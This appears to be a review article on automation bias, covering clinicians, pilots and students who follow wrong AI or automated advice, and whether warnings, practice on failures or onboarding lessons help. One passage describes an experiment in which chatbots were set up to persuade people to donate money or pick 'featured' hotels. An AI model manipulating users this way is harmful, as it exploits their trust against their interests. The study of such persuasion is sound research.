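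The drops in the table exaggerate the harm, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones and not with unaided reading. If inexperienced readers working alone would have put half the mammograms in the correct category, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 30, so only half of the 60-point gap would be harm. The form of the advice may also matter, because a reader can adopt a suggested category as the answer, while a mark only shows where to look.

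Wrong advice from people may mislead clinicians too. *Augmentation or erosion* describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert.

False marks can also mislead people who are inexperienced enough. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to search 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI program and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

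Three of the nine were residents (doctors still in specialist training) with at most a year of neuroradiology. They rated the harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with the false marks. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the marks, up from nine without AI. The three most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

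### Two studies in pathology

Pathologists routinely examine tissue under a microscope to estimate what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can wrongly come back negative. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage for 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI.

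The experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw 40% from the AI would typically settle on about 30%. The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, so moving only halfway towards a wrong figure can turn a correct estimate into an incorrect one.

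In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had been right without it gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI figure. Rosbach and colleagues call this an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 include estimates in which such a reversal was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert had been right at first and the AI wrong in only 100 estimates, the same 38 reversals would mean that wrong advice misled experts 38% of the time. Some of the 38 reversals may also have had nothing to do with AI, which can't be ruled out because no one repeated the estimates without it.

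Experts made half the estimates under a ten-second countdown. These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. When experts were misled, however, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 without it. Experts under time pressure also generally moved further towards the AI's figure. This was reasonable, since AI reduced average error more under time pressure (from 15.3 to 12.2 points) than without it (from 13.6 to 11.7).

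*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the harm directly. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 115 biopsies from the larynx twice, once with AI and once without, in random order. The slides ranged from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can precede cancer) to invasive cancer. With AI, sensitivity for cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, a net gain of about 19 cancers detected in 312 readings of cancer slides.

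The pathologists still missed cancer in 35 readings with AI. The AI had also missed it in 19 of these, but the pathologist working alone had recognised the cancer in only five of those 19. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as overreliance would give 19 cases, although harm was demonstrable in only five. In 15 of the other 16 readings, the AI had correctly identified cancer and the pathologist overruled it, which is underreliance. A course that made these pathologists more sceptical of the AI might have prevented some of the five errors and added to the 15.

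### Who is most affected?

In most of these studies, wrong AI suggestions misled experienced clinicians less. The larynx study suggests, from only a handful of readings, that experienced clinicians' errors are also less serious. A recently qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted suggestions that a cancer was low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Two head and neck specialists also missed cancers that the AI had missed, but called them high-grade dysplasia, which is a less dangerous mistake. Rosbach and colleagues found more generally that experts with over 15 years' experience moved less far towards the AI's figure than those with under five.

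But moving less towards the AI can also mean ignoring its good advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) suggests that specialty training helps clinicians tell good advice from bad. In this simulation, 20 radiology residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong.

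Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. On a scale of 1 to 5, the seniors' median confidence was 5 in right estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. The seniors' advantage probably came from knowing more about breast disease, since nobody had taught them anything special about the AI.

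The largest of these studies, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found no such pattern. It analysed how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI. Radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a lesion or fluid in the lungs, and the error was the distance from a reference value. AI lowered some radiologists' average error by as much as 1.4 points and raised others' by up to 1.3.

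Radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit from AI help. Yu and colleagues used all three to split the radiologists into a group expected to gain more and a group expected to gain less, but the first group improved by 0.07 points and the second by 0.09. Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. It appeared to do so only when the team measured skill and benefit on the same cases, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a case will tend to do better on it next time, with or without help. Inaccurate AI predictions, however, did make radiologists' judgements worse.

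These results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of AI over all cases, whereas the studies that found experience protective mostly looked at what happens when the AI is wrong. Beginners may lose most from bad advice and also gain most from good advice, so averaging the two effects could make them look like experts. In the aneurysm study, for example, AI raised the residents' sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66% (a fall that could be due to chance). The studies with the largest differences also included beginners, while half of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had more than about six years' experience.

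Teaching could be another reason. Before the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists had an introduction to the AI system and saw examples of its predictions, which may have given the less experienced ones some of the judgement that others had acquired at work. We can't tell whether it did, because every participant had the same introduction. A trial among physicians who had all taken a course on AI has the same limitation. Wrong predictions still did harm in the X-ray experiment despite the introduction.

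### Better on average, worse where the AI is wrong

Clinicians may still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Even if clinicians find far fewer of the cancers that AI misses, they can find more cancers overall because they catch more of those it marks.

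Suppose one reader screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and the AI program misses eight of the cancers. At the rates Taib and colleagues measured, the reader would find about 5.7 of those eight without AI and 3.1 with it. To make up for that loss, AI would have to help the reader find about three more of the 72 cancers it marks, a gain of roughly four percentage points. In the team's test set, where the program missed 14 of 40 cancers, the gain would have to be about 17 points.

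AI may help and mislead radiologists in the same way, by drawing their attention to the areas it marks. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they distinguished cancers from normal cases slightly better and looked longer at the areas that contained lesions. Their reading time did not change, so they presumably spent less time on the rest of the image. This helps if the AI has marked the right place, but it could lead them to miss a cancer elsewhere.

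### From planted errors to daily practice

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than clinicians see at work, so they cannot show how often wrong advice misleads clinicians in practice. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms in the eye-tracking study and on half the scans in the aneurysm study. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, as did researchers in Milan. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* calls that rate far higher than a deployed tool's.

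It is unclear whether these experimental conditions exaggerate or understate how much wrong advice misleads clinicians. Readers may be more careless than they would be at work because no patient suffers if they follow bad advice. But frequent errors give them more chances to become suspicious than a reliable program in a clinic would. Kim and colleagues also showed readers five correct examples beforehand to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan itself.

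False alarms can be a worse problem in daily practice than in the laboratory. Aneurysms are rare, and Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have one, only about one in nine positive results from a typical program is real. A resident who uses such a program every day will see many false marks and may learn to dismiss them. On the same assumptions, the program misses an aneurysm in fewer than two scans per thousand, so readers get almost no practice at catching its misses. The aneurysm study did not test such misses, but many of its readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity and worried little about them.

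Simulated aids add another distortion, because the researchers choose which answers are wrong. In the study with invented breast cases, the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, even for cases with clear signs of cancer. Real programs tend to fail on images that are also hard for people. In the larynx study, the six cancers that pathologists missed along with the AI all had awkward cuts, damaged tissue or an unusual appearance, which helps explain why the pathologists had usually missed them without AI too. If researchers plant errors in easier cases, clinicians start with more correct decisions that bad advice can overturn.

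A program's error rate can also change after a clinic buys it. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned that even experienced readers used to a good program might not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine makes the program less accurate. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of images representative of its patients.

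## Does telling people that an aid can fail change what they do?

Skitka clearly warned the students in the flight simulation about both kinds of mistake the monitor made, missed events and wrong instructions, and told them where on the same screen to find the correct information. Students with the monitor still missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it.

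The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, for example to respond to a gauge in its red danger zone when the gauge was normal. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and nine followed all six. Skitka made no direct comparison with the students who had no monitor, because they had no instructions to follow. But the totals imply that those students handled practically all of the corresponding events correctly, so the errors made by following the monitor were mostly harmful overreliance.

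The warning may have helped. Skitka warned everyone who had the monitor, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with, and unwarned students might have followed all six wrong instructions. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit who had completed two five-minute practice flights. Still, they often overrelied on the monitor despite an accurate warning, even though they could check it by glancing at another part of the screen.

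### Did the doubters do better?

On average, the students thought the monitor failed about three times as often as it did, so a lack of pessimism was apparently not the problem. Some doubted it more than others, though, and Skitka's report contradicts itself about how they fared. According to the text, students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors. The table of correlations shows the opposite. The more wrong instructions a student thought the monitor had given, the fewer errors that student made, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and zero would be none.)

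The table is almost certainly right. The text treats the students' estimates of how often the monitor failed as a measure of how reliable they thought it was, so Skitka seems to have misread high failure estimates as high opinions of the monitor. The table also fits the students' other answers, since those who believed that following the monitor made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), Skitka's group also found later, in 2000, that people who believed computers make better decisions committed somewhat more commission errors, though the relationship was weak.

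The doubters did better, but their doubt may not have been the reason. Students gave their estimates after flying, and those who had checked the gauges would have noticed more of the monitor's mistakes, so checking could have produced the doubt. Doubt also accounted for only about 19% of the variation in commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). A feeling that the monitor had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map was a much better predictor, accounting for about 44% (a correlation of 0.66).

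### Three kinds of instruction

Skitka's second experiment compared three instructions about checking the monitor. It used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. All of them were told that the monitor was highly but not perfectly reliable, and each then received one of the instructions.

| Instruction | Wrong directions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the monitor against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
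| You must check the monitor against the gauges and map | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people tend to overrely on such aids and make two kinds of error, which you can prevent | 2.59 |

The third group spent a few minutes learning what omission and commission errors are and how each happens. These students followed 43% of the wrong directions, compared with 64% in the first group, so they made about a third fewer commission errors.

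The kind of instruction made no significant difference to omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the monitor failed to announce. Skitka also tried adding a second crew member and displaying the word "Verify" with every direction from the monitor, but neither reduced omission or commission errors. In the published version of the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also conclude that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

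It is less clear that the explanation itself made a difference. The third group heard it together with an order to check, so the fair comparison is with the second group, which heard only the order. Skitka reports that the third group did significantly better than the second. But given the spread of scores in the report, and with only about 32 crews or solo students in each group, a gap as small as 3.31 to 2.59 could be chance. The gap between the first and third groups probably is not. Learning about automation bias may have added something to a firm order to check, but this experiment is too small for us to be confident that it did.

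Skitka also counted only errors made when the monitor was wrong, but the lesson's effect on joint performance depends partly on what students did when the monitor was right. In the first experiment, the monitor handled 88 of 100 events correctly. If a lesson prevented 1.25 commission errors in a session like that but led students to mishandle 1.25 more of those 88 events (about 1.4%), the total number of errors would stay the same.

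That may not have happened here, because students who checked a correct direction would have seen from the gauges that it was right. The main drawback of checking was the time it took, since a gauge in the danger zone returned to normal after ten seconds and students could then no longer respond. A radiologist who becomes warier of an aid runs a greater risk, because no infallible gauge shows which of the aid's marks are right.

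The lesson probably worked on one kind of error because a wrong direction gives people something to check. It appears at a particular moment and concerns a particular gauge or point on the map, so a student who remembers the lesson knows where to look. When the monitor misses an event, no prompt appears. The third group was told to watch the gauges even without a prompt, but that meant watching four gauges and a map for the whole flight while steering. People reading mammograms face the same problem when a prompt is missing.

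### Pilots who knew better

Professional pilots have far more training than students and more reason to take an engine fire seriously. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During their preparation, they were reminded that a real engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the alerting system's message. The system then falsely reported an engine fire.

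Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They would have passed a written test on the alerting system's limits, which is a good reason not to judge a training course by such a test.

An earlier simulation compared pilots who used a paper checklist with pilots whose electronic checklist sensed the state of the aircraft. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the electronic version wrongly advised shutting down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots using it shut the engine down, compared with a quarter of those using paper. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, so the pilots had the information they needed.

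In the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making pilots accountable for their performance. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If feeling accountable does help, telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them feel it.

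The pilots in that study also tended to remember seeing signs that had not been there. This is a problem for any training that relies on people learning from their own mistakes. A pilot who falsely remembers other signs of a fire believes that they checked, so they will not think a lesson about failing to check applies to them.

Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced of these pilots were more prone to omission errors. In most of the medical studies, by contrast, wrong AI suggestions misled experienced clinicians less than inexperienced ones. This may be because clinicians' experience is mainly with the disease, which helps them judge a suggestion, while pilots' experience includes thousands of hours in which the automation worked. That would also explain why even experienced mammogram readers miss cancers when an aid doesn't flag them, but nobody has tested this explanation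 by comparing the two professions.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center put professional pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them too. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study could not show whether the second pilot helped. This is one reason Skitka ran the experiment with students.

### Is automation bias beyond the reach of training?

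*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Taken literally, that claim holds in these experiments. Even the students who had learned about automation bias followed more than two in five wrong directions, and they missed as many unannounced events as the other students.

But instruction can be worthwhile without preventing errors completely. Skitka and colleagues had reported a decade earlier that commission errors dropped from 3.84 to 2.59 with instruction, so the claim should not be read to mean that instruction makes no difference. Skitka was more hopeful, telling Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers but that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate step available. The second experiment gives some support to that advice for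 commission errors, but none for omission errors.

Skitka's students only listened to an explanation, so their results say little about whether practice on an aid's actual failures would work better.

### Lessons for people who use AI

People who use a chatbot have no gauges to check it against, and its output can be an argument or a plan instead of a single direction. They also use it for many kinds of task, some of which it does well and some badly. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, researchers tested how professionals cope with this. They randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering (how to phrase requests to a model). The journal *Organization Science* published the results in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026).

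Some consultants worked on developing and marketing a new product, a task that suited GPT-4 well. Others worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would fail, which required combining evidence from a spreadsheet and interviews. On this case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The average drop was 19 percentage points, a figure that MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* also reports.

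The overview did not protect the consultants, because both groups with GPT-4 did much worse than the group without it. It may even have done harm, since the consultants who had the overview were reportedly 11 points less accurate than those who used GPT-4 without it. One explanation is that learning to write better prompts made consultants more confident in the answers, or made the wrong answers more convincing. But the overview mainly taught consultants how to get more out of GPT-4, so its failure is weak evidence against teaching people what a model cannot do. It is better evidence that general training in using AI should not count as training in overseeing it.

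General distrust would also have hurt results. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and produced results of about 40% higher quality. They needed to recognise which tasks suited it, but tasks that seem equally hard to a person can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a consultant who had memorised its weaknesses in 2023 would now distrust AI on many tasks that current models do well. Lessons about specific limits therefore need frequent updating.

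Courses for the general public, often called AI literacy courses, usually teach how AI works. According to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), evaluations typically ask only how literate people feel afterwards. Fan and colleagues also measured behaviour, in an experiment with 274 American adults in December 2025. Roughly half watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The others took a tutorial in which they played the part of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated example answers to questions, and chose between pairs of answers to earn a higher reward. The tutorial also explained how such models can produce false statements, and how they persuade people through emotional appeals and personalised messages.

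Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no stated purpose, or recommended hotels, highlighting some as "featured". Participants who had taken the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher than those who had watched the video (55.2 versus 51.4 out of 70). Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower. For example, if half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 1% lower, so the true effect could be very small.

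The tutorial changed people's behaviour, but it did not necessarily reduce their errors, because giving to a children's charity is not a mistake and a featured hotel may be a good choice. The share of people persuaded fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, as would happen if the tutorial made people more resistant to any request from a chatbot. They may also have become more discriminating. Among those who paid, people who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the chatbot with no stated purpose ($43 against $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the tutorial may have changed who refused.

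Trust in AI does not explain the difference in behaviour. On a seven-point scale, it fell from 5.13 to 4.70 after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video, perhaps because both mentioned AI's limitations. The two falls did not differ significantly, but the tutorial made people harder to persuade than the video did. Fan and colleagues would have missed this advantage if they had measured only trust. In the hotel task, people who had taken the tutorial even rated the chatbot as more ethical.

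### Why knowledge does not become checking

Someone who follows a wrong direction from an aid may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have seen that evidence and followed the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call these weak and strong automation bias, respectively. Teaching people how reliable an aid is should help them weigh conflicting evidence but may not make them look for it.

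Skitka tried to separate the two possibilities with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided 18 times which engine to shut down, and each time they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. A general bias towards the computer should have made them side with it too often.

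Most participants chose whichever source was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and discounting what they saw. However, the scenario made the decision much easier than it would be in a cockpit, because it presented the conflict and the reliability figures side by side. The result shows that people can use knowledge of reliability when everything is in front of them, but it doesn't rule out strong automation bias at work.

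Jovchevski and colleagues report a similar pattern in other work by Skitka's group. When all the evidence was easy to see, people's beliefs about computers strongly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. When evidence was harder to obtain, effort and attention mattered far more. A warning about reliability is therefore more likely to help people who can already see the contrary evidence than people who must search for it.

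Checking an aid takes effort in every case but helps only when the aid is wrong. Skitka's monitor gave six wrong directions in 100 events, so a student who checked every event would catch one wrong direction in about 17 checks. With an aid that errs once in a thousand cases, catching one error would take about a thousand checks. A person can know exactly how often the aid fails and still decide that the next check isn't worth the effort, or gradually stop checking without ever deciding to.

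People may leave a mistake they have noticed if correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. A lesson may change those attitudes, but it doesn't remove the extra work. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on AI to save time and reduce their workload. Someone with a deadline may accept an answer they don't fully trust.

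Attention is also limited. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Skitka's students had to steer while watching the gauges. Those with an automated monitor checked the gauges less, but they did not steer measurably better than those without one, and they found the work no easier.

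Divided attention cannot be the whole explanation, because automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found it in people reading scans for cancer and interpreting electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with no second task. Giving people fewer tasks may therefore reduce automation bias without eliminating it.

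Even someone with time and attention to spare needs to know when to check. The word "Verify" on Skitka's display did not help students identify suspect directions, because it appeared with every direction, right or wrong. It only reminded them of a rule they had already heard, and it did not appear when the monitor missed an event, which was when they most needed a reminder.

People may also check less because they feel that checking is no longer their job. According to Aviation Today, Skitka compared this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, with the computer as another member of the team. This would fit the high error rates among students who felt that the monitor had taken over responsibility. It might also help explain why a second crew member brought no improvement, since both students were responsible for watching the gauges and each could assume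 that the other or the monitor would notice a problem.

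## Does practice on an aid's failures work better than a warning?

Skitka's lesson on automation bias did not help students notice events that the monitor failed to announce. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn more from experiencing such failures themselves. Participants ran AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits until there is a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. An aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis and a recommended response. The operator sends a repair order, which works only if the diagnosis is right. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

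The simulation shows a reading, such as a tank level or a gas flow, only when the operator clicks on it, and then for ten seconds. The computer logs these clicks, so the researchers did not have to ask operators how carefully they had checked. For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to verify it. An operator's score was the share of these readings they opened before ordering the repair, from 0 to 1. To measure how closely operators watched for faults without an alarm, the researchers counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault.

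### Practice on missed alarms

In the group's first experiment, some of the 24 participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Bahner and colleagues report that those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about a fifth of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test. Practice also did not seem to make people watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

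Bahner and colleagues then tried practice on missed alarms. Their participants, all engineering students, first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session, they all learned to use AFIRA and heard a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of them, AFIRA also missed two of the ten faults in training. These students kept a record of every fault, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had done. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, with 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

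| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were tiny. The percentages for the first missed alarm fit eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. A gap this wide is still unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

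The students with only a warning caught up after one failure. The practised group did equally well both times, so the second fault was probably no easier to spot. The others had apparently learned from the first. On this measure, students learned as much from one live failure as from two in training. But a first failure in training does no harm. In a real spacecraft, the 80% would have let cabin conditions become extremely critical before they noticed anything.

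This is a better result for omission errors than Skitka's lesson achieved, although the tasks differed. Bahner and colleagues had no unwarned group, so their study cannot show whether the warning helped. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment in which 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples, found that a warning reduced the bias they picked up from an AI system. The practised students in Bahner's study opened about a third more readings, but Bahner and colleagues did not report whether they did worse on the side tasks as a result.

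### Doubt did not spread

When AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. By then, everyone had worked through two missed alarms in the test, the second immediately before the wrong diagnosis. Those misses gave them good reason to doubt the aid, but their doubt about its alarms apparently did not extend to its diagnoses. The first experiment had suggested the same in reverse, since practice on wrong diagnoses did not make people watch more closely for missed alarms.

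Practice made the students more careful about one function without making them suspicious of everything, which is closer to distinguishing between functions than to general distrust. Bahner and colleagues consider this selectivity desirable in principle. An aid may have unreliable alarms and excellent diagnoses, and an operator who doubted both would waste time and might reject good advice.

Practice has to include every kind of failure that matters, as Bahner and colleagues recommend, but trainers can only stage failures they have thought of. If the Berlin result holds for mammography, showing readers examples of false prompts in the British CAD trial's introductory session would have done little to prepare them for cancers that CAD left unmarked.

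### Looking without seeing

Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully. During the first nine faults, they had also opened only 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who caught the error. But about a fifth of the students who followed the diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Participants who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the figures did not fit, while those who missed it spent no more time than when the aid was right.

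In a second experiment, with 88 engineering students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after opening all the necessary readings. Only one of the five could report the contradictory evidence correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the flow had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

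The students may instead have seen the low figure and misremembered it after deciding, as some pilots in Mosier's study remembered signs that had not been there. Either way, these students would have earned full marks in a course that taught checking as a routine and graded people on how many readings they opened. Asking trainees what a reading shows and whether it fits the diagnosis would be safer.

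### After one wrong diagnosis

The best Berlin evidence on wrong diagnoses comes from the same 88 students. All had passed a test of finding faults by hand and had been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. AFIRA gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving the wrong diagnosis that served as the test. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had met one (5%). The difference is statistically significant but rests on only 11 errors.

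In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of this experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe two feedback loops. Each time the aid is right, people trust it a little more and may check it a little less. When they skip checks and nothing goes wrong, they learn that skipping is harmless and do it more. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. After the early wrong diagnosis, students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

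Students who had met the early failure continued to open more of the necessary readings than the others did (97% compared with 92%), even after their trust had recovered. A trainer who used trust questionnaires to decide when people needed a refresher might therefore order one too early. The extra checks did not measurably increase the time students took to accept a diagnosis.

A rise from 92% to 97% seems too small to explain a fall in errors from 20% to 5%. Perhaps the early failure also made students pay more attention to what they opened, or perhaps a few students had been skipping many checks, which the average would not show.

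### Lessons about a particular AI

AFIRA had two main functions, so trainers could stage a failure of each. A program that recognises objects in photographs or answers exam questions can fail in far more ways, so a trainer has to choose which failures to show. Such lessons, given before people start work with an AI system, are usually called *onboarding*.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) describes a method that used nine examples chosen to show where the AI was better or worse than the person. The learner answered each one or deferred to the AI, then saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two similar examples, and wrote a sentence about when to defer. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* that only half of these learners accurately described the AI's weak and strong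 areas. That half performed better afterwards, though they may have been more able to begin with.

Mozannar and colleagues therefore gave people the rules ready-made. Their software looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group, for example as uncongested highways at night. In each lesson, learners try a case from the group and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule and browse more examples. Later, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

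The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Everyone first received a card describing the AI. For the photograph task, the card listed the program's accuracy as 78% overall, 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, and 62% for those with one to four. Because even the people without lessons had this detailed description of the program's limits, this was a fairly demanding test of whether practice adds anything.

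| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised joint accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, to a level above that of either the person or the AI alone. Participants who had taken the lessons used the AI's answer more often, on 25.5% of images instead of 16.5%, and decided faster, so the improvement did not come from making people warier.

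It is less clear that the written rules mattered, because most of the gain could have come from practice with feedback. A group that practised on examples with feedback but received no rules reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than the card alone, but with about 50 people in each group, it was not clearly worse than the 82.6% reached with the rules either. The two courses also used different methods to choose their examples.

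On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. GPT-3.5 did have weak subjects that lessons could have covered, but the software Mozannar and colleagues used was not very good at finding and describing them. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

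Stringham and colleagues also thought joint accuracy was the wrong measure. They gave 20 people much the same lessons and asked them, before and after, whether they would use the AI for each question. Eighteen became better at anticipating its errors. But their accuracy fell in four subjects, and on machine learning questions it dropped from 50% to 8%, apparently because people applied rules where they did not fit. The study had no untaught group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions twice.

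Anticipating errors is a fair measure of what people have learned, but not of whether the lessons are worth giving. Suppose the AI gets 60% of questions right in its worst subject and a person working alone gets 50%. Someone who learns that the AI is weak in this subject and stops using it there will lose ten percentage points of accuracy. A lesson about a weakness helps only where the person can do better than the AI, or can ask someone who can. That was probably true more often for traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally accurate overall, than for exam questions, where people were 20 points behind.

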